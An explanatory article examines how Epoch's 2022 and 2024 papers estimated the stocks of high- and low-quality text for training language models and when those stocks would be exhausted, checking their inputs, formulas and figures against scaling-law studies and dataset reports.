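# High-Quality and Low-Quality Text in Epoch's Forecasts of When Language Data Runs Out

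## What the forecasts measure and why text was sorted into two grades

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly on text that people have written, and for years the largest datasets kept growing. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) at the research group Epoch (now Epoch AI) forecast that developers would exhaust "high-quality" language data before 2026 and "low-quality" language data between 2030 and 2050. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) dropped this division in *Will we run out of data?*. They estimated a single stock of public human text, worth around 300 trillion tokens after adjustments for quality and repetition, and expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year.

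Each forecast compares projections of the data stock, which is the total amount of text that exists and could in principle be used for training, and dataset size, which is the amount of distinct text used to train one model. The exhaustion year is the year in which the two projected curves meet. "Running out" means that after this year, developers can no longer enlarge their datasets with human text faster than people write it. Existing text remains available, since training does not use it up and many developers can train on the same text.

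### Tokens, pretraining and the web

A language model processes text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. Epoch estimates that one token is about 0.8 English words. It bases this on web pages, where common tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) average up to 4.4 characters per token, while an English word with its space takes about 5.5. A trillion tokens is therefore about 800 billion words, and a 100,000-word book is about 125,000 tokens. Epoch counted its stocks in words in 2022 and in tokens in 2024, so comparing them requires this conversion. The conversion is less accurate for anything but ordinary English. Program code and mathematics, for example, break into shorter tokens.

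In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. The text needs no labels, so almost any writing can be used, and most training text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes a free crawl of more than two billion web pages about once a month, and most open training datasets start from its archive.

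Raw web pages contain a lot of repetition. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word English sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a dataset that had already been cleaned and deduplicated. One of their two tools deletes any run of 50 or more tokens that also occurs word for word elsewhere. The other compares documents by the short word sequences they share, which catches pages that differ only in a date or a place name. Near-duplicates made up 3% of the documents in C4 and almost 14% of those in a collection of news articles. Models trained on the cleaned text copied memorized passages a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy or better. Because of this repetition, a raw word count overstates the amount of distinct text in a data stock.

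Deduplication leaves behind plenty of text that is unique but useless, which developers remove with quality filters. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) lists the usual kinds. Some developers train a classifier to tell known good text from ordinary crawled pages, and others write rules by hand. A third method scores each page by its perplexity, a measure of how badly an existing language model predicts it, and keeps the pages in the middle of the range. All of these methods are proxies for how much a page improves a model trained on it.

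An epoch, in lower case, is one full pass through a training dataset and is unrelated to the organization. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an openly released model, reports that training for a single epoch had been standard practice for the previous two years. Under that practice, a model that trains on a trillion tokens needs a trillion tokens of distinct text, so the length of training determines how much text is needed.

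### Compute and the square root

Developers measure the cost of training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them one addition or multiplication. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training, the total compute C is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

A fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Compute-optimal training chooses the split that gives the best model. Until 2022, developers followed a 2020 recommendation by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI to put most of any increase in compute into model size. With ten times the compute, they would train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Under this rule, the need for text grew much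 more slowly than compute, so developers had little reason to worry about the supply.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned Kaplan's rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three approaches, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of various sizes under each to find the size with the lowest loss, the measure of prediction error. Each budget had a clear best size, and smaller or larger models did worse. The best number of tokens grew as compute to the power 0.51. The other two approaches gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.54, compared with 0.27 for Kaplan's rule. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the gap to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate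 schedule for every run, regardless of length, and so had understated what the shorter runs could achieve.

DeepMind then tested the new rule on a large model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

An exponent of one half is a square root, and the relation follows in two lines from Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Put N = D/20 into the formula above:

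C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D², and so D ≈ 1.8 × √C.

The square-root rule gives 1.4 trillion tokens for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, as it should. With a hundred times the compute, a developer needs ten times the text, compared with about three and a half times under Kaplan's rule. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model of 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, about 700 times what GPT-3 used. Epoch already had projections of how much compute developers would be able to afford, and it used the square-root rule to convert them into projections of dataset size.

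The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than one of the fits behind it. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues partly reconstructed the DeepMind data and found that the published curve from the third approach fit the data poorly, but their own fit still agreed with the ratio. Schaeffer and colleagues reached about the same ratio after altering the inputs in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025).

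Developers do not always follow the Chinchilla ratio, which minimizes only the cost of training. A company that serves a model to millions of users also pays for every answer, and a smaller model trained on more text, an "overtrained" one, is cheaper to run. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of data notes on models that anyone can download, reported in August 2025 that recent ones had trained on 20 times more data per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio, and that the figure had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. If r is the number of tokens per parameter, the formula becomes D = √(r × C/6), so a twentyfold rise in r means about 4.5 times as much text for the same compute. As long as r keeps rising, datasets grow faster than the square root of compute.

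### Why developers graded their text

Quantity alone would have made the forecast a matter of counting words. Developers in 2022 did not treat all words alike, though, and GPT-3 shows why. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had nearly a trillion words of Common Crawl to hand, enough to train their largest model without showing it the same passage twice. They found that lightly filtered crawl text was of lower quality than curated text, meaning text from chosen sources such as books and Wikipedia. So they kept only pages that resembled a set of good reference texts, removed near-duplicates and added curated collections. Filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They then drew on the curated collections more often than their size warranted:

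| Source | Epochs | Share of training mix | Size in billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 2.9 | 22% | 19 |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 |
| Common Crawl, filtered | 0.44 | 60% | 410 |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 |

The model was trained on all of Wikipedia more than three times, but on less than half of the filtered crawl. Repeating text can cause overfitting, in which a model fits its training text so closely that it does worse on new text. Brown and colleagues accepted a little overfitting in exchange for better data.

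The standard example of such a mix is the Pile, a free 825-gibibyte English dataset that Gao, Biderman and colleagues assembled from 22 sources for the open research group EleutherAI and described in *The Pile* (2021). It includes biomedical and physics papers, books, court opinions, patents, program code, film subtitles and Wikipedia. Web pages make up only about 28% of the training mix, and more than a third of those come from a collection that used Reddit votes as a sign that a linked page was worth reading. Large developers also used the Pile. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) lists eleven of its components among the training data for a 530-billion-parameter model, along with two Common Crawl snapshots and two smaller web collections.

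Gao and colleagues also tested whether the mix helped. They trained three identical models of 1.3 billion parameters on 40-gigabyte samples of the Pile, of raw Common Crawl and of CC-100, a filtered version of the crawl. The Pile model predicted held-out text from all 22 sources better than the other two did. On WikiText, a benchmark made from Wikipedia articles, its perplexity (lower is better) was 5.6, compared with 8.3 for the CC-100 model and 11.8 for the raw crawl model.

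These results are weaker evidence for a quality gap than they appear to be. The held-out text came from the same sources as the Pile's training text, including Wikipedia. On LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, the Pile model got 50.1% right and the CC-100 model 49.7%, a negligible difference. A model trained on raw Common Crawl even beat the CC-100 model on the Pile's test set. Gao and colleagues suspected the cause was CC-100's filter, which removed pages that were too different from Wikipedia or too similar to it, and with them much of the crawl's variety. The experiment showed that training on papers and code makes a model better at papers and code, but it could not show that curated text would still be better training data than web pages chosen with a better filter.

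In 2022 it was nevertheless prudent to treat high-quality text as special. Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that larger datasets would help only if the data was high-quality. Together with their finding that the optimal dataset size grows with roughly the square root of compute, this made the supply of high-quality text seem like the quantity to measure.

### From a blog post to two papers

The first person to press the point in public was a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, in a July 2022 post on the forum LessWrong with the title *chinchilla's wild implications*. The post started from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted in their third approach:

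L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss. E is the part no model can remove, because language is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters and the third is the penalty for too little data. With Gopher's numbers, nostalgebraist got about 0.05 for the second term and 0.25 for the third. Most of what Gopher could still gain would have to come from more text, and making it larger would barely help. (The constants belong to the fit that Besiroglu and colleagues later faulted, so the decimals deserve little weight. Chinchilla's win over Gopher points the same way without them.)

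nostalgebraist concluded that data was about to become the bottleneck for language models, and then went looking for how much text was left. The published papers were too vague to settle it. Developers described their web datasets loosely and seldom said how much more they could have collected.

In their 2022 summary, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch name nostalgebraist's post as their background. In their paper, they provided numbers that nostalgebraist had not found, projecting dataset sizes and making probabilistic estimates of the stocks of data. They estimated the stock of all language data and, separately, the stock of high-quality data, which they defined as the kind developers commonly used to train large models. They acknowledged that this practice could change, suggesting that developers might learn to extract high-quality data from low-quality sources.

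The same six people wrote both papers. Pablo Villalobos, the first author, studied mathematics and computer science and worked as a software engineer before turning to AI forecasting. Jaime Sevilla and Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch; Sevilla runs it, and Besiroglu, who also worked on the 2024 re-check of Chinchilla, has since left to co-lead a start-up, Mechanize, that builds training data and environments for AI. The others are Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, Lennart Heim, who works on computing power as a tool of AI governance, and Marius Hobbhahn, who builds models of AI timelines. The International Conference on Machine Learning published the second paper in 2024 as *Position: Will we run out of data?*

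Both papers share one entry on the preprint server arXiv, where version 1 is the 2022 paper and the current version is the 2024 paper. The entry opens on the 2024 paper, so a reader who follows an old citation to check the 2026 date will find one stock of text instead of two and a different forecast.

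## How the 2022 paper estimated the high-quality stock

Villalobos and colleagues relied on practitioners' judgment rather than measuring the quality of any text themselves. They looked at the datasets developers had assembled for large language models, which consisted mostly of books, news articles, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages, often with program code as well. They argued that text from all these sources had already passed some filter for usefulness or quality, and they used this as their working definition of high-quality data.

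The filter differs by source. News, scientific articles and open-source code have to meet professional standards such as peer review. A Wikipedia passage has to survive over time under the scrutiny of dedicated editors. Web pages need positive engagement from many readers, such as upvotes on a Reddit post that links to the page. Villalobos and colleagues also listed books as a source but named no filter for them.

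A web page can therefore be high-quality under this definition. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues described the 2022 high-quality stock as a roughly even mix of scraped web data and curated text. The 2022 paper compared text that had passed a filter with the total of all language data, which it called the low-quality stock, rather than comparing curated text with web text.

Less of the web half was selected by reader engagement than the definition suggests. Villalobos and colleagues gave OpenAI's WebText and DeepMind's MassiveWeb as examples of web text chosen by a proxy such as upvotes. But in *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) describe filtering MassiveWeb with simple rules that did not use reader engagement. A page had to contain between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, and at least two of eight common English words such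 as "the" and "with". Further rules dropped pages that repeated too many lines or phrases. These rules remove spam and gibberish but let through a great deal of ordinary writing that nobody has vetted.

This loosens the definition considerably. If a developer's own script counts as a quality filter, the amount of high-quality web text depends on how strict the script is, and nobody can look it up the way they can look up a number of books.

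### Shares from three training mixes

To turn the definition into a quantity, Villalobos and colleagues examined three training mixes: the Pile, MassiveText (the DeepMind collection behind Gopher and Chinchilla), and the mix Google used for its PaLM model. They concluded that a high-quality dataset usually consists of about 50% scraped user-generated content, 15 to 20% books, 10 to 20% scientific papers, less than 10% code and less than 10% news, plus small, very good sources such as Wikipedia.

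The three mixes differ more than this summary suggests. The shares below for the Pile come from Gao and colleagues, those for MassiveText as Chinchilla used it come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and those for PaLM come from a comparison of many models in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023).

| Training mix | Web pages and online conversation | Books | Scientific papers and abstracts | Code | Books, papers and code together |
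|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 35% | 15% | 27% | 8% | 50% |
| MassiveText | 55% | 30% | no separate part | 4% | 34% |
| PaLM | 78% | 13% | no separate part | 5% | 18% |

Only the Pile has a separate component for papers, so the figure of 10 to 20% does not describe any of the three datasets very well. MassiveText contains academic writing within its web pages, and Rae and colleagues found that four of the six largest sites in MassiveWeb were academic or scientific. Half of PaLM's mix is conversation from social media and forums, which is hard to reconcile with any of the filters in the definition.

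### Counting books, papers and code

Villalobos and colleagues then estimated how much text exists in digitized books, scientific papers and public code. They chose sources they could count, at least roughly.

For books they took two routes. The first starts from the number of books that publishers bring out in a year. If that number is P and has always grown at a steady rate g, then the total number ever published is

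P × (1 + e^(−g) + e^(−2g) + …) ≈ P/g.

At 4% growth, g is about 0.039, so the total is about 25 times one year's output. An old estimate of one million books published in 1996 implies 2.6 million a year by the 2020s at that growth rate, and some 66 million books in all. In the appendix, Villalobos and colleagues write "I don't trust this estimate" and widen the annual figure to between 500,000 and 4 million, based on internet sources that they also call unreliable. Only some of these books exist in digital form. E-books sell about a tenth as many copies as print books, and one count of Amazon's catalogue found 3.4 million e-books and 48.5 million print books, so the paper's estimate of the digitized fraction is 2 to 20%. Combining the low values and the high values gives a range of 250,000 to 20 million digital books.

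The second route was a direct count. Amazon's Kindle store had 12 million e-books and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, had 20 million books, which suggested a total of 10 to 30 million. Averaging the two estimates and assuming 100,000 words per book gave 0.62 to 1.8 trillion words, or about 6 to 18 million books.

DeepMind's holdings make this range plausible. Its MassiveText dataset contained 4 million books with 560 billion tokens, or roughly 450 billion words, and the average book had 120,000 tokens, close to the assumed length. A single developer therefore already held between a quarter and three quarters of the estimated supply. The estimate doesn't show how much more DeepMind could have obtained, because a count of Kindle titles measures how many books exist in digital form, regardless of who may copy them.

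Villalobos and colleagues based their count of papers on Khabsa and Giles (2014), *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, which used capture and recapture, a method for counting animals. An ecologist marks the fish in one catch and sees how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A smaller overlap implies a larger population. Khabsa and Giles used Google Scholar and Microsoft Academic Search as the two catches and estimated that at least 114 million scholarly documents in English were accessible on the web. Villalobos and colleagues raised this by half, to 170 million, because the Web of Science, a citation database, had grown from about 55 million papers before 2014 to 82 million. For length they used the Pile, where the average article from PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, takes up about 30 kilobytes, or 6,000 words at 200 words per kilobyte. They estimated that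 the papers contained 0.6 to 1 trillion words in total.

This number could be too low, because Khabsa and Giles offered their 114 million documents as a minimum, whereas the 2022 paper treats the scaled-up figure as a maximum. It could also be too high as a measure of freely available text, because Khabsa and Giles found that only 27 million of the documents, or 24%, were free to read. If that fraction had held until 2022, the freely available papers would have contained about 0.24 trillion words, well below the bottom of the published range. The range therefore covers papers that exist online, including those a developer would need a publisher's permission to use.

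Code was the hardest to count. GitHub, the largest host of public code, had archived 21 terabytes of repositories in 2020. Software Heritage, an archive of source code, held 13 billion files, which at 5 kilobytes each come to 65 terabytes. Repositories also store their own history, which adds about 100% of the code's size in a young project and 600% in an old one such as the Linux kernel. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the total was actual source code and counted each terabyte as 200 billion words. A quarter of 21 to 65 terabytes gives about 1 to 3.3 trillion words. Their published range is wider, 0.32 to 4.2 trillion, probably because the size of the stored history varies so much.

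The one-quarter figure is uncertain. It comes from MassiveText, whose GitHub subset takes up 3.1 terabytes on disk but, by the 2022 paper's estimate, contains only 844 gigabytes of code. The smaller figure matches the subset's 422 billion tokens at about two bytes per token. Villalobos and colleagues attribute the difference to repository history. However, Rae and colleagues describe the subset's documents as source code files, which would not include history, so the difference may have another cause. The Software Heritage figure of 65 terabytes also counts files, and without reducing it to a quarter, it would come to 13 trillion words.

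Counting code in words also understates how much there is, as the 2022 paper notes. At 200 billion words per terabyte, each word is five bytes long, and the DeepMind tokenizer needed one token for every 2.07 bytes of code. A word of code is therefore about 2.4 tokens, while a word of English is about 1.25. In tokens, the paper's range for code is roughly 0.8 to 10 trillion.

A later dataset supports the estimate's order of magnitude. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, Anton Lozhkov and colleagues at Hugging Face collected 113.7 terabytes of public GitHub code for The Stack v3. After they removed duplicates, poor files and personal information, 15.9 terabytes remained. At the 2022 paper's conversion rate, that is 3.2 trillion words, which is in the upper part of the range.

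### From the counts to 9 trillion words

The last step scales the counted sources up to the whole. If B, P and K are the words in books, papers and code, and s is the share of a high-quality dataset that these three sources fill, then the stock is

S = (B + P + K) / s.

Villalobos and colleagues assumed that s lies between 30 and 50%, "as found in current datasets". Each count spans a wide range, so a sensible middle value is the geometric mean, the square root of the lower end times the upper end. This gives about 1.06 trillion words for books, 0.77 trillion for papers and 1.16 trillion for code, or 3 trillion altogether. With s at 40%,

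S ≈ 3 trillion / 0.4 = 7.5 trillion words.

The published estimate is 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion. It comes from a probabilistic model, which uses whole distributions instead of single middle values. A simulation of this kind draws a value from every range, calculates S, and repeats the process many times. The results average more than 7.5 trillion because the inputs can raise S by more than they can lower it. A code count near the upper end of its range adds 3 trillion words to the total, while one near the lower end removes less than 1 trillion. Similarly, because the total is divided by s, reducing s from 40% to 30% raises the answer by a third, while increasing it from 40% to 50% lowers the answer by only a fifth. If each count follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with its published range as the 90% interval, the median is near 8 trillion words and the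 mean is near 9 trillion.

The lowest counts with the highest share give 3 trillion words, and the highest counts with the lowest share give 23 trillion. The published range is narrower because the simulation rarely draws such extreme values for all the inputs at once.

Nine trillion words is about 11 trillion tokens. The largest training dataset at the time had about 2 trillion words, so by this estimate datasets could grow only four- or fivefold before using up the high-quality stock.

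### Growth with the world economy

To estimate how fast the stock grows, Villalobos and colleagues divided its writers into two groups. Dedicated internet contributors produce Wikipedia and the filtered web pages, and their output should grow with the number of internet users. Scientists, authors and programmers produce the rest, and their output should depend on the share of the economy devoted to their work. Rich countries had spent a steady 2% or so of GDP on research and development for 20 years. If that share stays constant, professional writing grows as fast as the world economy, at about 4% a year. Judging by Web of Science figures, the number of papers grew at a similar rate, 4.5% a year.

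The 2022 paper applied a growth rate of 4 to 5% a year to the whole high-quality stock, including the web half, even though its own model for internet users gave about 8%. This simplification made little difference to the forecast. The stock would grow by 19% in four years at a rate of 4.5%, or by 28% if the web half grew at 8% instead. Language datasets were growing by more than 50% a year, so neither increase would have delayed exhaustion for long.

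### Whether a recipe can measure a supply

The formula for S works only if developers mix their sources in proportion to how much text exists, and the datasets that Villalobos and colleagues consulted show that they do not. News was the largest part of MassiveText, with 676 billion tokens, but made up only 10% of Gopher's training mix. Code had 422 billion tokens and made up 3%. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens included about a fifth of the news and an eighth of the code. The gap is wider for GLaM, a 2021 Google language model that the 2022 paper also cites as an example of common practice. Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) report in *GLaM* that their dataset had 650 billion tokens of news, which made up 2% of the training mix, and 143 billion tokens of filtered web pages, which made up 42%.

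We can test the method on MassiveText, which is known to contain 2.35 trillion tokens, by dividing the number of tokens in one part by that part's share of Gopher's training mix. Using books gives 560 billion / 0.27, or 2.1 trillion tokens, which is close to the true size. Using news gives 6.8 trillion, and using code gives 14 trillion. Pooling books and code, much as the 2022 paper pooled its sources, gives 3.3 trillion, about 40% too high. The estimate depends on which sources are counted, and the method offers no way to tell which ones will give an accurate result.

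Developers set these shares for other reasons. Rae and colleagues fixed code at 3% to give the model some exposure to code while training it mostly on ordinary text. They fixed Wikipedia at 2% so that the model would train on all of it once. For the other four sources, they tried seven combinations and picked one that did well on four test sets. More books helped with LAMBADA, a test made from novels, and more of the C4 web dataset helped with held-out pages from C4, so the chosen shares partly reflect the choice of tests. Du and colleagues likewise set their weights according to how each source performed in a small model, and they avoided repeating small sources too often. Longpre and colleagues found that developers rarely documented why they had chosen their data, and that without such records, others followed intuition and precedent.

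This practice continued after the forecast. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) lists the data mix for the last phase of training a model on the Common Pile, an open dataset of public-domain and openly licensed text. The developers used 12 gigabytes of open-access books twice and only a tenth of a 183-gigabyte collection of academic papers, so the books made up 16% of the mix and the papers 12%.

The estimated stock depends on the share of books, papers and code that developers chose for their training mix. With the same 3 trillion words of books, papers and code, the Pile's mix implies a stock of 6 trillion words, MassiveText's 9 trillion and PaLM's 17 trillion. PaLM's share is 18%, well below the assumed range of 30 to 50%, even though PaLM was one of the three datasets the range was supposed to describe. The share was lower still in Meta's LLaMA, which came out a few months after the forecast.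 Longpre and colleagues put it at 11.5%, which would imply a stock of 26 trillion words.

The estimate also departs from the mix of sources it assumes. In a dataset of 9 trillion words, a 15 to 20% share for books would be 1.35 to 1.8 trillion words. Only the upper part of the estimated range for books reaches that level, and the middle value would fill 12% of the dataset. A 10 to 20% share for papers would be 0.9 to 1.8 trillion words, but the range for papers ends at 1 trillion, and its middle value would fill 9%. Code has to make up the difference. It would fill 13% at its middle value and almost half at the top of its range, whereas developers had kept it below 10%. A developer who kept to 15% papers and used each paper once would run out of papers at a dataset of about 5 trillion words.

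Developers could get around this limit by repeating papers or by using more code. Gao and colleagues included the biomedical and arXiv papers twice in the Pile, but the 2022 paper defined dataset size as distinct text, so repeats would not count towards it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that the developers of PaLM and Gopher reported no tests to justify their small shares of code. The study's own experiments, with ten proportions of Python code, found that adding code could double the effective number of tokens even for tasks in ordinary language. A high-quality dataset of 9 trillion words was therefore possible, but its composition would have differed from that of the datasets behind the estimate.

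The largest gap in the high-quality estimate is web text. Villalobos and colleagues counted books, papers and code and assumed that these made up 30 to 50% of the high-quality stock. They did not count the other 50 to 70%, between 4.5 and 6.3 trillion words, which consists mostly of web pages and conversations, with some news and Wikipedia. For the low-quality stock, they did estimate the text in Common Crawl, at about 96 trillion words. Together, the two estimates imply that only about one crawled word in twenty was good enough to train on. That fraction follows from the number of books, papers and code files in the world and the proportions in which developers usually mixed them with web pages, rather than from filtering.

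Errors in the counts matter less than uncertainty about the number of good web pages, which a better count of books would not resolve. Excluding paywalled papers would lower the total by about half a trillion words before division, and a wrong discount for repository history could raise it by several trillion, but both sources can be counted again.

The authors described their insight into data quality as limited and said they knew of no research on the tradeoff between high-quality and low-quality data, so they forecast the two stocks separately. They thought it was unclear whether a large enough dataset could make up for poor quality. They also listed reasons their estimates of the stocks might be too low, including synthetic data (text that models generate) and spending by governments or large companies on new text for specialized fields.

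The caveat about extracting good text from poor sources applied most directly to the estimate, because a better filter would enlarge the half of the stock that nobody had counted. Villalobos and colleagues suggested in their summary of the paper that developers could train automatic measures of quality to find this text. In 2024 the authors cited RefinedWeb, a dataset made entirely of filtered web pages, as evidence that filtered web text could outperform curated sources.

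## How the 2022 paper estimated the low-quality stock

Villalobos and colleagues applied no filter when estimating the low-quality stock. They wanted the total amount of language data in the world, which nobody can count directly, so they built five models that estimate it in different ways. The table lists their results in trillions of words.

| Model | Median | 90% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
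| Common Crawl | 96 | 45 to 284 | 17% |
| Indexed websites | 221 | 52 to 6,530 | not given |
| Popular platforms | 441 | 121 to 1,460 | 8% |
| Internet users | 2,010 | 647 to 6,280 | 8% |
| Recorded speech | 146,000 | 34,100 to 428,000 | 5% |
| All five combined | 741 | 69 to 71,300 | 7% |

The paper's caption to these figures wrongly describes them as estimates of high-quality data. A reader who trusts the caption would put the high-quality stock at 741 trillion words, about 80 times the actual estimate of 9 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues' summary of the paper correctly describes the 741 trillion words as the total stock, but it also describes them as English, although the models cover people and web pages in every language.

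### Crawled and indexed pages

The Common Crawl model covers text that anyone can download. Each monthly crawl contained 5 to 10 terabytes of compressed plain text. About half of the addresses were new, so Villalobos and colleagues assumed that half of the text was new as well. After allowing for compression, they estimated that the archive gained 8.3 to 44 trillion words a year. The total of 96 trillion is about five years of crawling at the middle of that range. The 17% growth rate is therefore how fast the archive grows, not how fast people write. A new address can hold a copy of an old page, so the total includes a lot of repetition. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there, in the limit?* (2024), a blogger's attempt to count all the text in the world, puts the raw archive at 100 trillion tokens or more, which fits the estimate.

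Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, had tens of billions of pages with 500 to 50,000 words each. In the appendix, this gives 10 to 1,000 trillion words. The upper end in the results table is six and a half times higher, and they do not explain the difference. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the average page had about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or some 1,300 words, and that Google's index held 250 billion pages. The 2022 paper had therefore allowed for pages that were much too long and assumed too few of them, and the two errors partly cancel.

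### Text from internet users

Most text on the internet comes from ordinary users. The internet-user model estimates how much they write each year by multiplying the world's population by the share of people who are online and the number of words an average user writes in a year. Villalobos and colleagues took the population from United Nations projections. They modeled the share online with a sigmoid, a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off as it approaches 100%. They fitted the curve to data from 1990, when the share was about 0%, to 2018, when it was 50%. They kept the number of words per user constant because working out how culture and income affect it was beyond the scope of the paper.

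The 2024 paper reuses this growth model and writes it as a formula:

S(y) = D × ∫ H(x) p(x) dx / (H(y₀) p(y₀)), with p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.15(x − s))).

S(y) is the stock in year y, H is the population, p is the share online, and s is the year that share reaches 50%. D is the amount of text users write in a reference year y₀. The integral adds up all the years people spent online from 1950 to y. Dividing by the number of users in the reference year converts this sum into years of output at the reference rate. The published figures imply that by 2022 users had produced 12 or 13 years' worth of text at the 2022 rate, so one more year added about 8% to the stock.

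Villalobos and colleagues assumed that a user writes between 10,000 and 100,000 words a year. Five ten-word text messages a day add up to about 18,000 words a year, and a professional writer can finish a 100,000-word book in six months. With about 5 billion users, the total is 50 to 500 trillion words a year. Over 12.5 years, that gives 625 to 6,250 trillion words, which is almost exactly the published interval.

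The stock grows more slowly in this model as the accumulated text gets larger and fewer people remain offline. Once nearly everyone is online, only population growth can raise the yearly output. Villalobos and colleagues expected the combined stock's growth to fall from 7% a year to about 1% by 2100.

The curve for the share of the world's population online has been fairly accurate so far. With the 2024 paper's steepness of 0.15, it gives 77% for 2026 using the 2022 paper's midpoint of 2018, and 82% using the 2024 paper's midpoint of 2016. The actual share is 76%, or 6.3 billion people, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies.

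Villalobos and colleagues tested whether such a model can predict how much people write by fitting three curves to the monthly number of Reddit submissions. An exponential curve could not reproduce the slowdown in Reddit's growth, and a sigmoid leveled off completely. The product of the two matched recent years best. It resembles a growing population multiplied by a rising share of people online.

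This test gives modest support, because a curve that combines two others has more freedom to fit any data, and a single site can follow an S-curve simply because it becomes popular and then runs out of new users. The test also counted submissions, so it could not check the assumption that each user keeps writing the same number of words. In the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues support that assumption better by citing data that show a roughly constant number of tweets per Twitter user.

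### The platform model, step by step

The platform model starts from three sources with published statistics. The amounts in the last two columns are trillions of words per year.

| Source | Inputs | What the inputs give | Range in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 500 hours of video a minute, 5 to 50% of it with speech, 9,000 words an hour | 0.12 to 1.2 | 0.13 to 1.3 |
| Twitter | 500 million tweets a day, 10 to 50 words each | 1.8 to 9.1 | 2 to 20 |
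| Blogs | 7.5 million posts a day, 100 to 1,000 words each | 0.27 to 2.7 | 0.2 to 2 |

The paper's ranges for the three sources add up to between 2.3 and 23 trillion words a year. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that these sources account for 5 to 40% of the whole internet, and their simulation gave a total of 8.9 to 110 trillion words a year. They then applied the growth model to estimate the stock, which is about 13.5 times the yearly output. The middle of the yearly range is 31 trillion words, and multiplying it by 13.5 gives about 420 trillion, close to the published median of 441 trillion.

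The upper estimate for Twitter, 20 trillion words a year, is an error. At 500 million tweets a day, it would require 110 words per tweet, more than the 280-character limit allowed. The error matters because tweets supply about six-sevenths of the text in the model. Educating Silicon uses an average of six words per tweet, based on figures Twitter released in 2018, and excludes the quarter of tweets that come from bots. This gives 0.8 trillion words a year, which would reduce the platform model's stock to about 110 trillion. But the blogger distrusted the six-word average because tweets in their own feed averaged 32 words, which would put Twitter back within the paper's range.

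The YouTube figure has better support. Educating Silicon estimates 5.2 trillion words, based on a research estimate of 14.7 billion public videos and the assumption that a quarter of them contain useful speech. The middle of the 2022 paper's range, accumulated over 13.5 years, gives a similar total of 5.5 trillion.

The share of 5 to 40% is the weakest input. Villalobos and colleagues cite no source for it, and its range alone can change the estimate eightfold.

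### Recorded speech

The largest estimate by far comes from the speech model. It assumes that each person says or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words a day and that people digitally record between 0.5% and 50% of them. Villalobos and colleagues based the daily count partly on a 2007 study that found an average of about 16,000 spoken words. Critics objected that the study's sample was small and that its results might not extend beyond college students, as Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues (2025) recount in *Are women really not more talkative than men?* Still, a better count of spoken words would hardly narrow the estimate, because the range assumed for the daily count spans only a factor of four, while the range for the recorded share spans a factor of a hundred.

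Villalobos and colleagues used these inputs to derive a range of 160,000 to 2.6 million recorded words per person per year. A simulation that treats all values within the two input ranges as equally likely gives nearly the same result. People record an average of about 25% of everything they say in that simulation, which is in effect the model's assumption.

That is far too high. Educating Silicon estimates that people speak 115 trillion words a day, and that they write about 0.6 trillion in instant messages and 0.5 trillion in emails. Phone calls add 1.9 trillion. Messages, emails and phone calls together come to 3 trillion words, less than 3% of the amount spoken.

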